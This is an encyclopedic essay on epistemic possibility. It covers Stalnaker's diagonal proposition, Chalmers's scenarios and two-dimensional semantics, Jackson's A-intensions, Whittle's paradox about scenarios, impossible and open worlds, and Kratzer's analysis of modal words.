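Stalnaker's tables cover every sentence, including those with ordinary names. Each row shows what the sentence expresses as people use it in the world considered as actual. The table's diagonal is the diagonal proposition, which he used to explain the astronomer's ignorance.

Stalnaker introduced the diagonal proposition in 1978 to explain conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of O'Leary, who has just met a man called Lloyd and has heard of I. L. Humberstone, who wrote the article "Direction of Fit". Daniels tells him, "Lloyd is I. L. Humberstone." This sentence expresses a necessary truth, which rules out no worlds, if the man wrote the article, and otherwise a necessary falsehood, which rules out all of them. O'Leary cannot tell which he has heard. Stalnaker assumes that a helpful speaker expresses the same proposition at every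 world that the people in the conversation treat as open. Daniels seems to have broken this rule, so O'Leary reinterprets the sentence as expressing the diagonal proposition, that the man he has met wrote the article.

In the 1978 paper, Stalnaker also suggested that a sentence is a priori exactly when its diagonal proposition is necessary, but he later withdrew the suggestion. As Chalmers explains, even the diagonal proposition of "1 + 1 = 2" is false at a world where people use "1" for the number 3 and "2" for the number 7.

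Ned Block and Stalnaker ask what must stay the same if we leave out worlds where the words have changed their meaning. If only the spelling must, no sentence passes the test of being true all along the diagonal. "Water is H₂O" does pass if "water" must keep its reference. The test gives the desired results only if words keep a meaning that is richer than spelling but independent of reference, and two-dimensional semantics was supposed to establish that there is such a meaning. Stalnaker concludes that the diagonal is not part of what a sentence means. It represents what people who are partly ignorant of the meaning can learn from an assertion, and which worlds belong in the table depends on the conversation.

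### Verifying and satisfying a sentence

Chalmers answers that what matters is what *we* should conclude about water if we learn that we live in the other world, regardless of what people there mean by "water". In his terminology, a world *verifies* a sentence when the sentence is true at that world considered as actual. The test is whether "If *D*, then *S*" is a priori, where *S* is the sentence and *D* is a complete description of the world. A world *satisfies* a sentence when the sentence is true at that world considered as counterfactual. The test is whether *S* would have been true if *D* had been the case. The XYZ world verifies "Water is not H₂O" but satisfies "Water is H₂O".

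We can combine the two tests to fill in the rest of the table. "Water is H₂O" is false in the bottom left cell because we can accept, without doing any chemistry, that if the watery stuff is in fact XYZ, then water would not have been H₂O even if the watery stuff had been H₂O.

*D* must not contain names or words for natural kinds. Otherwise we could put "water is H₂O" into the description of the XYZ world, and that world would no longer verify the right sentences. Chalmers therefore describes worlds in general terms, such as "a clear liquid with a certain structure". He assumes that with enough information of this kind, we could work out whether any sentence is true, an assumption he calls *scrutability*.

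The new question removes the trouble with "1 + 1 = 2". If we suppose that people use "2" as a name for 7, we should still say that 1 + 1 = 2, and that those people use numerals differently. The new question also handles worlds where nobody speaks. "Language exists" is true whenever anybody says it, so if every row had to contain a speaker, the sentence would be true everywhere on its diagonal, even though we cannot know a priori that language exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a world that contains only a giant lump of salt. If our world is like that, there is no language, so the salt world verifies "Language does not exist".

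Yablo doubts that we can keep facts about our own words out of the test. In his view, if we suppose that horses have tails and that "wing", as I use it, stands for tails, it follows a priori that horses have wings. If he is right, we can make any sentence, even "1 + 1 = 2", false at some world considered as actual by supposing that its words mean something else. Chalmers replies that nothing about the bodies of horses follows from how someone uses a word. Yablo's inference seems correct only if "wing" has the same content where he mentions it and where he uses it, and the supposition gives us reason to doubt that it does.

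Soames objects that people in an XYZ world who say "water" are using a different word from ours, so we can't learn anything about what our word means from what theirs refers to. Chalmers (2006), in *Scott Soames' Two-Dimensionalism*, accepts the point about their word. He says it counts against a theory on which "water" is an indexical like "I", but not against his own, because verification does not depend on how anyone in the XYZ world speaks.

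### Centred worlds

Someone could have a complete description of their world and still not know who they are or what time it is. For example, they could know the whole history of our universe and be unsure whether it is now 2004 or 2005. Chalmers therefore usually takes the worlds in the rows to be *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with an individual and a time marked as the centre. "I" refers to that individual and "now" to that time, so a centred world verifies "I am hungry now" when the individual is hungry at that time.

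Soames asks how identical twins, Castor and Pollux, can each refer to himself as "I" if no description fits only one of them. Chalmers replies that the twins share a possible world but not a centred world, because one centred world has Castor at its centre and another has Pollux. The columns do not need centres, because when Castor says "I could have been a sailor", he is talking about worlds where Castor is a sailor, and we need not mark anyone in those worlds as the centre.

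"Water" also needs a centre. In Putnam's original story, XYZ is on a distant planet in our own universe, so one world contains both liquids. "The watery stuff" fits both, so it doesn't determine which is water. A better rule is that "water" picks out the watery stuff that the individual at the centre is acquainted with, which is H₂O for us and XYZ for the inhabitants of the distant planet.

Frank Jackson thinks that many readers of Putnam have overlooked this. His example of an *egocentric* belief is that there is a blowfly above his head. The belief can be true only if the world contains a blowfly and a head, but no list of worlds captures the fact that the head is his. In *Perception, Representation, Language*, Jackson (2012) argues that we need centred worlds very often, because so many of our claims come from what we perceive. Each centred world is an ordinary possible world with a place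 marked in it, so using them does not add a second kind of possibility.

### "Necessarily" and "knows" in one sentence

Chalmers holds that "water" always has both a primary and a secondary intension. "A priori" concerns the primary intension of a sentence, and "metaphysically necessary" concerns the secondary. "Water" may therefore seem ambiguous, but each use of the word has both intensions, so one use is enough in the sentence "It is metaphysically necessary but not a priori that water is H₂O."

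Sentences in which one such expression governs another are harder to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Soames made these a major part of his case in 2005. Under a simple rule for "knows", "Ana knows that *p*" is true at a world if and only if, in that world, she knows something with the primary intension of *p*. The difficulty appears when we apply this rule to "Water is the watery stuff".

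1. The primary intension of "Water is the watery stuff" is true everywhere, so Ana could know it at the XYZ world by reasoning alone. Suppose that she does.
2. By the simple rule, "Ana knows that water is the watery stuff" is true at the XYZ world.
3. But "Water is the watery stuff" is false at the XYZ world considered as counterfactual, as the top row of its table shows.
4. So "Necessarily, if Ana knows that water is the watery stuff, then water is the watery stuff" is false.

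This cannot be right, because nobody could know something false.

The simple rule also has more ordinary problems. If I say "John believes that I am hungry", I do not mean that John has a belief he would express by saying "I am hungry". Chalmers says that, as far as he knows, no two-dimensionalist has defended such a rule in print. On his own account, "John believes that *p*" is true when John has a belief with the structured secondary intension of *p* and an *appropriate* structured primary intension, where the context determines what is appropriate.

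If we treat "knows" in the same way, the argument about Ana fails at step 2. When we say that water is the watery stuff, we are talking about H₂O. In the XYZ world, the belief that Ana expresses with the same words is about XYZ, so it has a different secondary intension. In that world she does not know that water, in our sense of the word, is the watery stuff, so she no longer makes the sentence in step 4 false. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". Chalmers wants the condition to be loose enough that Pierre can have beliefs about London under either of his names for it, yet strict enough that Lois Lane does not believe that Clark Kent can fly. He gives no general rule for this.

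The difficulty returns if we replace "Ana knows that" with "it is a priori that", which does not depend on what anyone in the XYZ world believes. Three plausible claims then conflict:

- "Water is the watery stuff" is a priori but contingent.
- Whatever is a priori is necessarily a priori.
- Necessarily, whatever is a priori is true.

The first two claims imply that it is a priori at every world that water is the watery stuff. Together with the last claim, this implies that water is the watery stuff at every world, so the sentence is not contingent. Graeme Forbes presented puzzles like this in 2011. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers and Brian Rabern reply that the conflict comes from common assumptions about apriority and necessity, and that every semantic theory must address it. They seem to be right, because the derivation does not use tables or intensions.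 Kripke would face the same conflict over the standard metre. Still, a two-dimensionalist who accepts contingent a priori truths has to reject one of the other two claims, and both are hard to give up.

### Jackson's single space of possibilities

Chalmers leaves open whether epistemic possibility needs points of its own that are not possible worlds, but Jackson thinks it does not. In *Possibilities for Representation and Credence* (2011), Jackson accepts that our credence in a sentence is the sum of our credences in the possibilities that fit it, but argues that explaining this by distinguishing conceptual from metaphysical possibility is a mistake. He holds that there is one space of possibilities and that the tables account for the apparent difference.

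Jackson's main argument in *Why We Need A-Intensions* (2004) is about communication. A sentence gives information by separating some worlds from the rest, just as pointing to an entry in a timetable gives information by separating one departure time from the others. "There is water" and "There is H₂O" are true at the same worlds considered as counterfactual. But Jackson points out that before Lavoisier, people who said "There is water" were conveying that there was watery stuff, not telling one another where to find H₂O. The claim that there is watery stuff is true at exactly those worlds that, considered as actual, make "There is water" true. Jackson calls this set of worlds the *A-intension* of "There is water", with "A" for "actual".

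The single space is appealing because it explains deep epistemic possibility as truth at some possible world considered as actual, without any worlds where water is not H₂O or Hesperus is not Phosphorus. But Jackson has to assume that whenever reasoning alone leaves a claim open, some possible world verifies it. Yablo suggests a counterexample. Perhaps God exists necessarily or could not have existed, and reasoning cannot settle which. One of the two answers would then be true at no possible world, and the reference of "God", unlike that of "water", does not seem to depend on which world is considered as actual. Chalmers denies that there are such necessities, but he can allow for them by letting some scenarios be something other than possible worlds. Jackson would have to give up his single space to do the same.

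He must also say that mathematical discoveries do not narrow down the possibilities. Jackson compares "There are equilateral triangles" with "There are equiangular triangles", which are true at the same worlds. He mentions the response that the two sentences differ in meaning but represent the world in the same way. This is plausible for triangles, but it does not explain what a mathematician is unsure about before the Riemann hypothesis is proved.

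### Do speakers know what fixes reference?

Jackson also assumes that speakers know which properties fix the reference of their words. He compares words to the flags that ships once flew to warn of disease. As he remembers it, a yellow flag meant yellow fever, and it was useful only because sailors knew the connection. He thinks that "water", too, could be useful in conversation only if its users associated it with some property. They may be unable to put the property into words, and it may be vague or vary somewhat from person to person.

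Alex Byrne and James Pryor doubt that speakers have this knowledge. As Chalmers presents their objection, two-dimensional semantics requires each name to be associated with a property that at most one thing has, and requires the speaker to know a priori that the name's bearer has it. Many people who use the name "Gödel" know of no such property. Putnam said he could refer to beeches even though he could not tell them from elms.

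Jackson replies that Putnam does know a difference, which is that experts in his community call only one of the two trees "beeches". Other knowledge may be implicit. Logic students can usually tell good formulas from bad ones, and say where a bracket is missing, before they learn the definition of a well-formed formula. Similarly, people who hear Putnam's stories largely agree on which liquids to call "water". Jackson holds that whatever property guides their verdicts is the one that fixes the word's reference.

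Soames objects that this would make description theories impossible to refute, since every counterexample would just reveal another hidden description. He also points out that Kripke's arguments require speakers to judge only some cases correctly. Chalmers agrees that Kripke's method does not presuppose two-dimensional semantics. But he thinks the method cannot refute it either, because an intension is only a record of the verdicts and does not have to match any description. Similarly, philosophers have repeatedly failed to define "knows" in simpler terms, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about who knows what in various possible worlds.

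Chalmers can also avoid Byrne and Pryor's objection more easily than Jackson, because he requires only that speakers could work out who or what a name stands for, given enough information about the world and ideal reflection. They need not know a property that identifies its bearer. The drawback is that a word may have different primary intensions for different people. For example, a man's wife may use "Bill Smith" and "William Smith" interchangeably, while a colleague who knows him under both names has not realised that they belong to the same man. Chalmers accepts this and treats primary intensions as belonging to particular uses of a word. Jackson, however, wants to explain how people communicate, so he needs speakers to associate much the same properties with their words.

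Chalmers and Jackson also need the verdicts to be a priori. Block and Stalnaker object that when we judge that water is XYZ if the watery stuff is XYZ, we rely on background knowledge that comes from experience. Chalmers and Jackson answer that we can add any relevant information to the description of the world, and that experience then plays no further part in justifying the verdict. Timothy Williamson, among others, is not convinced. He thinks experience trains the skill we use to judge imaginary cases, even if it does not supply a premise.

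Chalmers points out that even people who agree with the critics can use the verdicts to fill in the diagonal. The diagonal for "Hesperus is Hesperus" would still be true at every world, and the one for "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would still be false at some world. But the diagonal would lose its link with apriority, which this account of deep epistemic possibility depends on. Strict epistemic possibility does not require that link. When the astronomer says that Hesperus may not be Phosphorus, there has to be a world that she cannot rule out and that she should describe, if it is her own world, as one where Hesperus is not Phosphorus. It does not matter whether her ability to describe it correctly comes from experience.

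## Separate worlds for epistemic possibility

Two-dimensional semantics requires a possible world for every claim that reasoning alone leaves open. A more direct approach is to use a separate set of points for epistemic possibility. A model of what Kripke knew before he examined the lectern can then include a point where that very lectern is made of ice, even though it is not made of ice in any possible world.

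Soames has a simple account of what these points could be. He takes a possible world to be a maximally detailed property that the whole universe could have had, and calls such properties *world-states*. An ordinary object could have had some properties that it lacks, but not others. Kripke's lectern could have stood in a different room, but not have been made of ice. We can still conceive of it as made of ice, and we need experience to find out that it isn't. Soames thinks the same is true of the universe. Some maximally detailed properties are scenarios but not possible worlds, because the universe could not have had them, but we can coherently conceive of it as having them and cannot know a priori that it doesn't.

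On this account, what is metaphysically possible depends on which scenario is actual. Soames's example is the desk in his office. Someone who has never seen it can conceive of one scenario where its maker used mahogany and another where the maker used oak. If the mahogany scenario is actual, the desk could have had a different stain but could not have been made of oak, and the reverse holds for mahogany if the oak scenario is actual. We can represent this with a metaphysical accessibility relation that never links a mahogany scenario to an oak one. Both scenarios are epistemically accessible to someone who hasn't seen the desk. When she sees that it is mahogany, she rules out the oak scenario and can work out that the desk could not have been made of oak.

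This relies on the notion of a property that the universe *could* have had, so it does not define metaphysical possibility. It also helps with only some of Kripke's examples. Soames thinks that the proposition that Hesperus is Phosphorus is knowable a priori, so none of his scenarios makes it false, and the ancient astronomer still has no scenario to rule out. If the Riemann hypothesis is knowable a priori, the mathematician who doubted it in October 2026 is in the same position.

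### Building scenarios from descriptions

Chalmers wants his scenarios to cover the astronomer as well. His central requirement, *Plenitude*, is that a sentence is epistemically possible if and only if some scenario verifies it. He means deep epistemic possibility, which a sentence has when reasoning alone cannot rule it out.

Centred possible worlds meet this requirement unless there are necessary truths that every centred world verifies but no one can know a priori. Chalmers doubts there are any, but other philosophers accept views that imply them. Some theists think that an omniscient being exists necessarily but that reasoning alone cannot establish this. Some philosophers think that the fundamental laws of nature hold in every possible world but that we need evidence to discover them. Someone might also think that the Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is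 a necessary truth that no possible being could know a priori. Chalmers wants an account of scenarios that all these people can accept, so he builds scenarios directly from the notion of what reasoning leaves open.

1. He starts with an idealised language that allows infinitely long sentences. It excludes words that give competent speakers different a priori knowledge, as most proper names do.
2. A sentence *d* of this language is a *complete description* if reasoning alone cannot rule it out and it leaves no question open. This means that for every sentence *s* of the language, reasoning alone can rule out either "*d* and *s*" or "*d* and not *s*".
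3. Two complete descriptions belong to the same scenario if each implies the other a priori. A scenario is the class of all the complete descriptions that are equivalent in this way.
4. A scenario verifies a sentence if its descriptions imply that sentence a priori.

A tiny language might have only two simple sentences, "The coin landed heads" and "An omniscient being exists". If reasoning alone settles neither, there are four scenarios, one for each combination of answers. The two scenarios without an omniscient being correspond to no possible world if the theist is right, but may well correspond to possible worlds if the theist is wrong. We construct the scenarios the same way in both cases, so we can use them without first settling the metaphysics. Adding "The Riemann hypothesis is true" to the language produces no further scenarios if the hypothesis is a priori, because reasoning would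 rule out every description that denies it.

Plenitude also requires that we can extend every sentence that reasoning leaves open into a complete description. Chalmers argues that we can know a priori that every true sentence has such an extension. The world itself leaves no question open, so we can add other truths to the sentence until no question remains. So if we could show by reasoning that a sentence has no complete extension, we would also show that it is false, and reasoning would not leave it open. But if a sentence had no complete extension, we should be able to discover this by reasoning. Every sentence that reasoning leaves open should therefore have one. Chalmers admits that this is not a rigorous proof, since a sentence might lack a complete extension without anyone being able to know it.

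Scenarios also differ from possible worlds in how they treat individuals. When we discuss a possible world where Nixon lost the election, we can stipulate that we mean Nixon. But Chalmers sees no good answer to which planet is Venus in a scenario where one planet shines in Hesperus's place in the evening and another shines in Phosphorus's place in the morning. He therefore builds the individuals in a scenario out of language too. The evening planet is the class of all terms that, according to the scenario's description, stand for the same thing as "Hesperus". We cannot identify it with any particular planet in another scenario. Numbers are an exception, because anyone who understands "2" can know a priori which number it stands for.

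A drawback of this approach is that it does not model possibilities about particular objects. Chalmers knows that the cup on his desk is brown but not how old it is, and it is natural to say he is considering different possibilities for that very cup. He accepts that such talk makes sense but thinks it needs another model. In one such model, which he compares to Soames's treatment of epistemic possibility, the same objects can be identified across scenarios, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in all of them. Chalmers is happy for philosophers to use different models for different purposes.

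Scenarios can also differ in what they represent as metaphysically possible. If we cannot rule out by reasoning that there is only one possible world, some scenario verifies "There is only one possible world". Chalmers suggests giving each scenario its own collection of supposedly possible worlds, much as each of Soames's scenarios has its own range of alternatives. Chalmers himself thinks every scenario corresponds to at least one centred possible world, so he agrees with Jackson that a single space is enough, but unlike Jackson he thinks a separate space of scenarios is coherent and useful.

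### A paradox about scenarios

Whittle argues that the natural accounts of scenarios are inconsistent. He begins with an account on which there is a scenario for every complete and logically consistent description. A description here is a class of propositions with sentence-like parts. The inconsistency arises from descriptions that are about scenarios.

1. Choose a property with no internal logical structure. Being green is a plausible example, while being green or tall is not.
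2. Let *X* be any class of scenarios. The claim that the scenarios in *X* are green and all other scenarios are not is bizarre, but it involves no logical contradiction.
3. Some complete and consistent description therefore includes this claim, and by the account there is a scenario that fits the description. Call it *w*(*X*).
4. Different classes have different scenarios. If *v* belongs to *X* but not to *Y*, then *v* is green according to *w*(*X*) and not green according to *w*(*Y*).
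5. Let *Z* be the class of every scenario *w*(*X*) that does not belong to its own class *X*.
6. *Z* is a class of scenarios, so it has its own scenario, *w*(*Z*). If *w*(*Z*) belongs to *Z*, then it does not belong to its own class, which is *Z*. If it does not belong to *Z*, then it meets the condition for belonging to *Z*. Either way there is a contradiction.

This is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not belong to themselves. Two scenarios form four classes (neither scenario, the first alone, the second alone, or both), so the account requires at least four scenarios. But four scenarios form sixteen classes, so it then requires at least sixteen scenarios, and so on. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members.

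An obvious repair is to require more than logical consistency and accept only descriptions that reasoning cannot rule out, as Chalmers does. Perhaps reasoning alone tells us that scenarios are not green, in which case this requirement excludes the scenarios that the argument needs. Whittle replies with another argument, which concerns what people think about.

Suppose we use centred scenarios and identify each proposition with the class of centred scenarios where it is true. For each proposition *P*, consider the claim that the person at the centre is questioning *P* and no other proposition, and that she has established nothing a priori.

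- Reasoning alone cannot rule out the claim. Then it is true in some scenario.
- Reasoning alone can rule out the claim. Then it is metaphysically possible for someone to establish a priori that the claim is false. Whittle assumes that she could do this while establishing nothing else a priori. Nobody can refute a priori something that is metaphysically possible, so there is also a scenario where she does this.

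In both cases *P* has its own scenario, where either *P* is the only proposition the person is questioning or a claim about *P* is the only thing she has established. No scenario can be of both kinds, because she has established nothing in the first kind and something in the second. So there are at least as many scenarios as classes of scenarios, and the contradiction follows as before.

### Why Kaplan's problem seems easier

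David Kaplan had already raised a similar problem for possible worlds. Suppose a proposition is a class of possible worlds. It seems that for each proposition there is a world where somebody asserts it and nobody asserts anything else, so each proposition would have a world of its own. We can again collect the worlds that do not belong to their own propositions, and this class is itself a proposition. The world where somebody asserts only that proposition would belong to it if and only if it did not.

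Whittle thinks we can answer Kaplan much as David Lewis did, by denying that people can assert every proposition. Kaplan's argument itself identifies a proposition that nobody could assert on its own. An English speaker may seem to assert it by saying that people in this world assert exactly one proposition and that this world does not belong to it, but we already know that some sentences seem to say something and yet express no proposition. The standard example is "This sentence is not true". Whittle also borrows one from Kripke. Suppose Nixon's only remark about Watergate is that everything Dean says about it is true, while Dean's only remark about it is that everything Nixon says about it is untrue. Each remark looks meaningful, but we cannot consistently call either true or false.

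According to Whittle, this answer is not available for scenarios. Someone can deny that a claim is metaphysically possible without holding that anyone could discover the impossibility. But a claim is epistemically impossible only if somebody could rule it out by reasoning, and that reasoner provides the extra scenario in Whittle's argument.

Whittle concludes that any consistent account must exclude some descriptions that nobody could rule out, which conflicts with the basic idea of epistemic possibility. One could also sort scenarios into levels, so that each describes only things from lower levels. He finds this unattractive because one reason for wanting scenarios was to avoid sorting propositions into levels.

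### Too many scenarios to form a set

Chalmers agrees that Lewis's answer is hard to extend to scenarios, since reasoning does not seem to rule out infinite beings who can think infinitely complex thoughts. He instead rejects the claim that there are more sets of scenarios than scenarios. Cantor's theorem applies to sets, and Chalmers thinks there are too many scenarios to form a set, just as there are too many sets to form a set of all sets.

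Chalmers argues, without relying on thoughts or propositions, that no set could contain all the scenarios. For any infinite number κ, it is epistemically possible that the universe contains at least κ separate atoms, each of which has or lacks some simple property. There are 2^κ ways to distribute the property among κ atoms, and 2^κ is greater than κ. Some of these distributions may be indistinguishable and so count as one scenario, but Chalmers argues that the number of scenarios still has no upper limit.

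If scenarios do not form a set, the content of a sentence cannot be a set of ordered pairs that match every scenario with a truth value. Chalmers proposes to treat the content as a rule for evaluating the sentence at any scenario. Mathematicians already use such rules. For example, the instruction "Take any set and form the set whose only member is that set" is clear, although there is no set of all the sets it applies to. There is a rule for every sentence, but we have no reason to think that there are more rules than scenarios.

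This answers the counting version of the paradox. But Whittle points out that considering only propositions definable in some simple language does not help, because he defines his problematic classes in very simple terms. Chalmers regards Whittle's version as a form of the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"). He concedes that the claim that the troublesome sentence expresses no proposition may be harder to defend for scenarios than for possible worlds, but he thinks that is a bad treatment of liar sentences anyway. If we instead give liar sentences some truth value other than true or false, we can do the same with the troublesome sentence. He also mentions that Kripke constructed a version of Kaplan's paradox with times in place of worlds, which suggests that worlds are not the source of the trouble.

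This reply does not solve the liar paradox, but it reduces the difficulty to a problem that everyone already has. Anyone who accepts it must also give up the simple view that propositions are sets of scenarios. Still, the damage seems limited, because the troublesome descriptions are about scenarios or people's attitudes to propositions, not about Hesperus, water or the lectern. For ordinary English, Chalmers thinks it would probably be enough to use scenarios that can be described by a possibly infinite list of finite sentences, and these scenarios do form a set.

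### Worlds where logic fails

None of these scenarios helps describe what is possible for a person who has not finished reasoning. In *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, Jago (2009) starts from the fact that logic can be surprising. For example, under the logician's definition of "if", given any two claims, either the first implies the second or the second implies the first. This surprises students who accept the definition. If people gain information by ruling out possibilities, and they gain information from a proof, then the proof must rule something out. It cannot rule out a logically possible scenario, so Jago infers that some scenarios are logically impossible.

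In 1975 the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* published two papers on this idea, Jaakko Hintikka's "Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated" and Veikko Rantala's "Urn Models". Hintikka proposed that some of the worlds a person cannot rule out are logically impossible, but in ways too well hidden for her to notice. Rantala's models make this precise for words like "every" and "some". We can evaluate "Everyone admires someone" by imagining that we draw one person from an urn and then another. The urn's contents stay the same between draws in an ordinary model, but can change in an urn model. A world where they change can look normal to someone who considers only a few draws at a time.

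A simpler and more permissive version, also associated with Rantala, allows any logical law to fail. It divides the points of a model into logically possible worlds and impossible worlds.

- At a logically possible point, the usual clauses apply. For example, "*p* and *q*" is true exactly when *p* and *q* are both true.
- At an impossible world, the valuation gives every sentence its truth value directly, including complex sentences. "*p* and *q*" can be true there even if *p* is false.
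- "She knows that *p*" is true at a logically possible point *x* if and only if *p* is true at every point, of either kind, that *x* epistemically reaches.

An argument counts as valid if it preserves truth at every logically possible world. Impossible worlds therefore make no difference to arguments without epistemic words, but they make some arguments about knowledge invalid.

We can use this clause to model the woman who knows that the library closes at noon on Saturdays and that it is Saturday afternoon, but has not put the two facts together. Let *p* be "It is Saturday afternoon" and *q* be "The library is closed". The model has one logically possible point *a*, which represents her actual situation, and one impossible world *i*. She cannot rule out either, so *a* epistemically reaches both.

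| | At *a* | At *i* | Does she know it at *a*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | True | True | Yes |
| If *p*, then *q* | True | True | Yes |
| *q* | True | False | No |

At a logically possible point, *q* must be true if the first two sentences are. At *i* it can be false, because the valuation sets the value of "if *p*, then *q*" independently of the values of *p* and *q*. So she knows the premises without knowing the conclusion. Telling her the relevant law of logic might not help, because we can also make "If *p*, and if *p* then *q*, then *q*" true at *i*. She would then know this too, and still not know that the library is closed.

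Whether the library may be open, for all she knows, depends on whether "not *q*" is true at *i*, which the table leaves unsettled. If it is true there, the standard clause for "possibly" makes "The library may be open" true. If it is false there, it is not epistemically possible for her that the library is open, even though she does not know that it is closed. This would fit Weatherson and Egan's judgment that she should not say that the library may be open. But it breaks the usual equivalence between "possibly *p*" and "not necessarily not *p*", which relies on "not" behaving normally at every accessible point.

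The point *r*, where the Riemann hypothesis is false, can now be an impossible world where the axioms of arithmetic are true. A mathematician who could not rule out *r* in October 2026 spoke truly when she said that the hypothesis may be false. If her credence in the hypothesis was 0.9, she could assign the other 0.1 to worlds like *r*. Possible worlds alone would not allow either result.

Impossible worlds need not be anything very strange. If scenarios are classes of sentences, for instance, an inconsistent class exists as surely as a consistent one. Schoonen argues that people who study the meaning of natural language can treat impossible worlds as instruments and leave the question of whether they exist to metaphysicians. Deciding which impossible worlds to use is a more serious problem.

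### Ruling out the obvious

If we allow them all, then for any collection of sentences, however absurd, there is a world where exactly those sentences are true. A model can then represent someone who knows that it is raining and windy but not that it is raining, or someone for whom it is epistemically possible that 0 is 1. Chalmers (2001) points out in *The Nature of Epistemic Space (2001 version)* that beliefs would then divide up the worlds only in a trivial way. Believing a sentence would exclude the worlds where it is not true, but we could infer nothing interesting about what else the person believes.

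Bjerring wants to model people who are neither this incompetent nor logically omniscient. These people rule out worlds where obvious logical falsehoods are true, but may fail to rule out worlds where only complicated ones are. Bjerring concludes that successful constructions that remove the obviously impossible worlds and keep the rest are "hard, if not impossible to find".

One proposal is to measure how obvious a falsehood is by the number of steps needed to refute it, and to remove every world that contains a sentence we can refute in, for example, ten steps. This test is too weak because it applies to sentences one at a time. We can refute neither "It is raining" nor "It is not raining" by logic alone, so a world where both are true passes. A world with *p*, "if *p*, then *q*" and "not *q*" passes too. Chalmers credits Bjerring with showing that worlds that meet this condition are extremely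 unconstrained.

We could instead require that no short proof leads to a contradiction from *any* combination of sentences true at a world. This is too strong if the worlds are complete, in the sense that for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. Bjerring argues that all inconsistent scenarios are then trivially impossible. We can see why from a long proof that leads from the axioms to the Riemann hypothesis by steps that are each obvious. The axioms are true at *r* and the hypothesis is false, so the proof must have a first line that is not true at *r*. Since *r* is complete, the negation of this line is true there, and so are the earlier lines from which it follows in a single step.

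The same reasoning applies to any complete world with a contradiction that takes a long proof to derive, because it must also contain a contradiction that a short proof can derive. If we remove all the worlds with obvious contradictions, only logically consistent worlds remain, and everyone is logically omniscient again.

### Incomplete worlds and vague boundaries

One solution is to let worlds be incomplete. A year before Bjerring's thesis, Jago used worlds where each sentence's truth value is independent of every other's, so that *q* can fail to be true without "not *q*" being true. Following the philosopher Graham Priest, he calls them *open worlds*. At an incomplete version of *r*, the axioms and the negation of the Riemann hypothesis are true, but for most lines of the proof, neither the line nor its negation is true. To derive a contradiction from what is true there, someone would first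 have to prove the hypothesis.

Jago ranks these worlds by how obviously impossible they are. He starts with basic impossibilities that any competent speaker would reject without inferring anything, such as "0 = 1", descriptions of round squares, and sentences of the form "*s* and not *s*". He adds a set of simple rules that we can expect any rational person to be able to use. A world's rank is the smallest number of steps needed to derive a basic impossibility by these rules from the sentences true there. At a world where *p*, "if *p*, then *q*" and "not *q*" are all true, one step gives *q* and another gives "*q* and not *q*", so the rank is at most two. The incomplete version of *r* can have a far higher rank.

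Jago thinks it is not always determinate whether a rational person must rule out a world or may leave it open. For him, an open world is a scenario if nobody would fall short of what we expect of a rational person by believing anything that is true there. These expectations are vague, as "bald" and "rich" are. We clearly expect people to reject round squares, and we clearly do not expect them to notice every well-hidden contradiction, but there are borderline cases in between.

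Jago considers two ways of representing this. On the first, there is a sharp line but we do not know where it is, so we can only assign credences to the claim that a given world is a scenario. He cites an argument from Stephen Schiffer against this view. Suppose Jack is a borderline case of being wealthy, old, stylish, bald and clever, and we give each of the five claims credence 0.5. If the claims are independent, our credence that Jack is all five should be 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But it seems wrong to be nearly certain that he is not all five. On the second view, which Jago prefers, a world is a scenario *to some degree* between 0 and 1. A logical truth can then be informative because it excludes some inconsistent worlds that are scenarios to a degree above 0.

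If an open world is inconsistent but no explicit contradiction is true there, then something that obviously follows in one step from truths at the world is not true there. Otherwise, however long the proof of a contradiction, every line of it would be true at the world, including the contradiction. Similarly, a mathematician who knows the axioms but not the theorem must fail to know some line of the proof even though she knows the lines from which it follows in a single step.

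The appeal to vagueness offers a way to accept this. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. Likewise, no single obvious step seems to be the one a competent person misses, although she does not know everything that a long chain of such steps would reach. In later work, some of it with Francesco Berto, Jago has defended the view that a rational but limited person always misses some obvious consequence of what she knows, but that it is never determinate which one.

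This explains why we hesitate to accuse the mathematician of missing a particular step. But not every case is vague. Suppose a student working through a proof writes down line 400 and goes to lunch. She knows line 400 and has not yet thought about line 401, but it is clear which step comes next. A defender could reply that she already counts as knowing line 401, because she would accept it as soon as she considered it. But she would then accept line 402 just as readily, and so on, so she would already count as knowing the whole proof. We can model her progress by removing more impossible worlds as she goes along. To explain why she rules out these worlds and not others, we still need an account of how she reasons, which Soysal and Onofri tried to provide for possible worlds.

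## Whether "might" fits the standard truth conditions

Scenarios and impossible worlds change what the points in a model of knowledge represent, but they barely change the clause for "possibly". A claim is still epistemically possible when it is true at some accessible point. The objection from logical form concerns this clause, and it is easiest to assess against Angelika Kratzer's work, the best-known attempt to apply the clause to ordinary English.

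### One meaning and many backgrounds

Words like "must" have several uses. Menéndez-Benito (2007) takes three examples from Kratzer. The speaker has in mind the evidence in "John must have been the murderer," the law in "John must go to jail," and the state of John's nose in "John must sneeze."

One explanation is that "must" is ambiguous, as "bank" is. The handbook article *Modality* (2011) gives three arguments against this. First, the same range of uses appears in French, Italian, Tamil, Malay and Cairene Arabic, and it would be a strange coincidence if so many languages had the same accidental ambiguity. Second, "may" would need a separate meaning for each source of permission, since "John may watch TV" could report permission from his father, his mother, a dormitory or a prison. Third, someone can say "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV" without repeating herself, so "may"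 there does not already mean "his father permits". It must have a neutral meaning, which makes the others unnecessary.

*What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (Kratzer 1977) gives each modal word a single meaning. "Must" means "at every world in a certain range", and "may" means "at some world in a certain range". A *conversational background* fixes the range. The speaker can state the background with an "in view of" phrase, and otherwise the context supplies it. Formally, a background assigns a set of propositions to each world, and the range for a given world consists of the worlds where all the propositions assigned to it are true. This defines an accessibility relation, where *y* is accessible from *x* when everything the background assigns to *x* is true at *y*.

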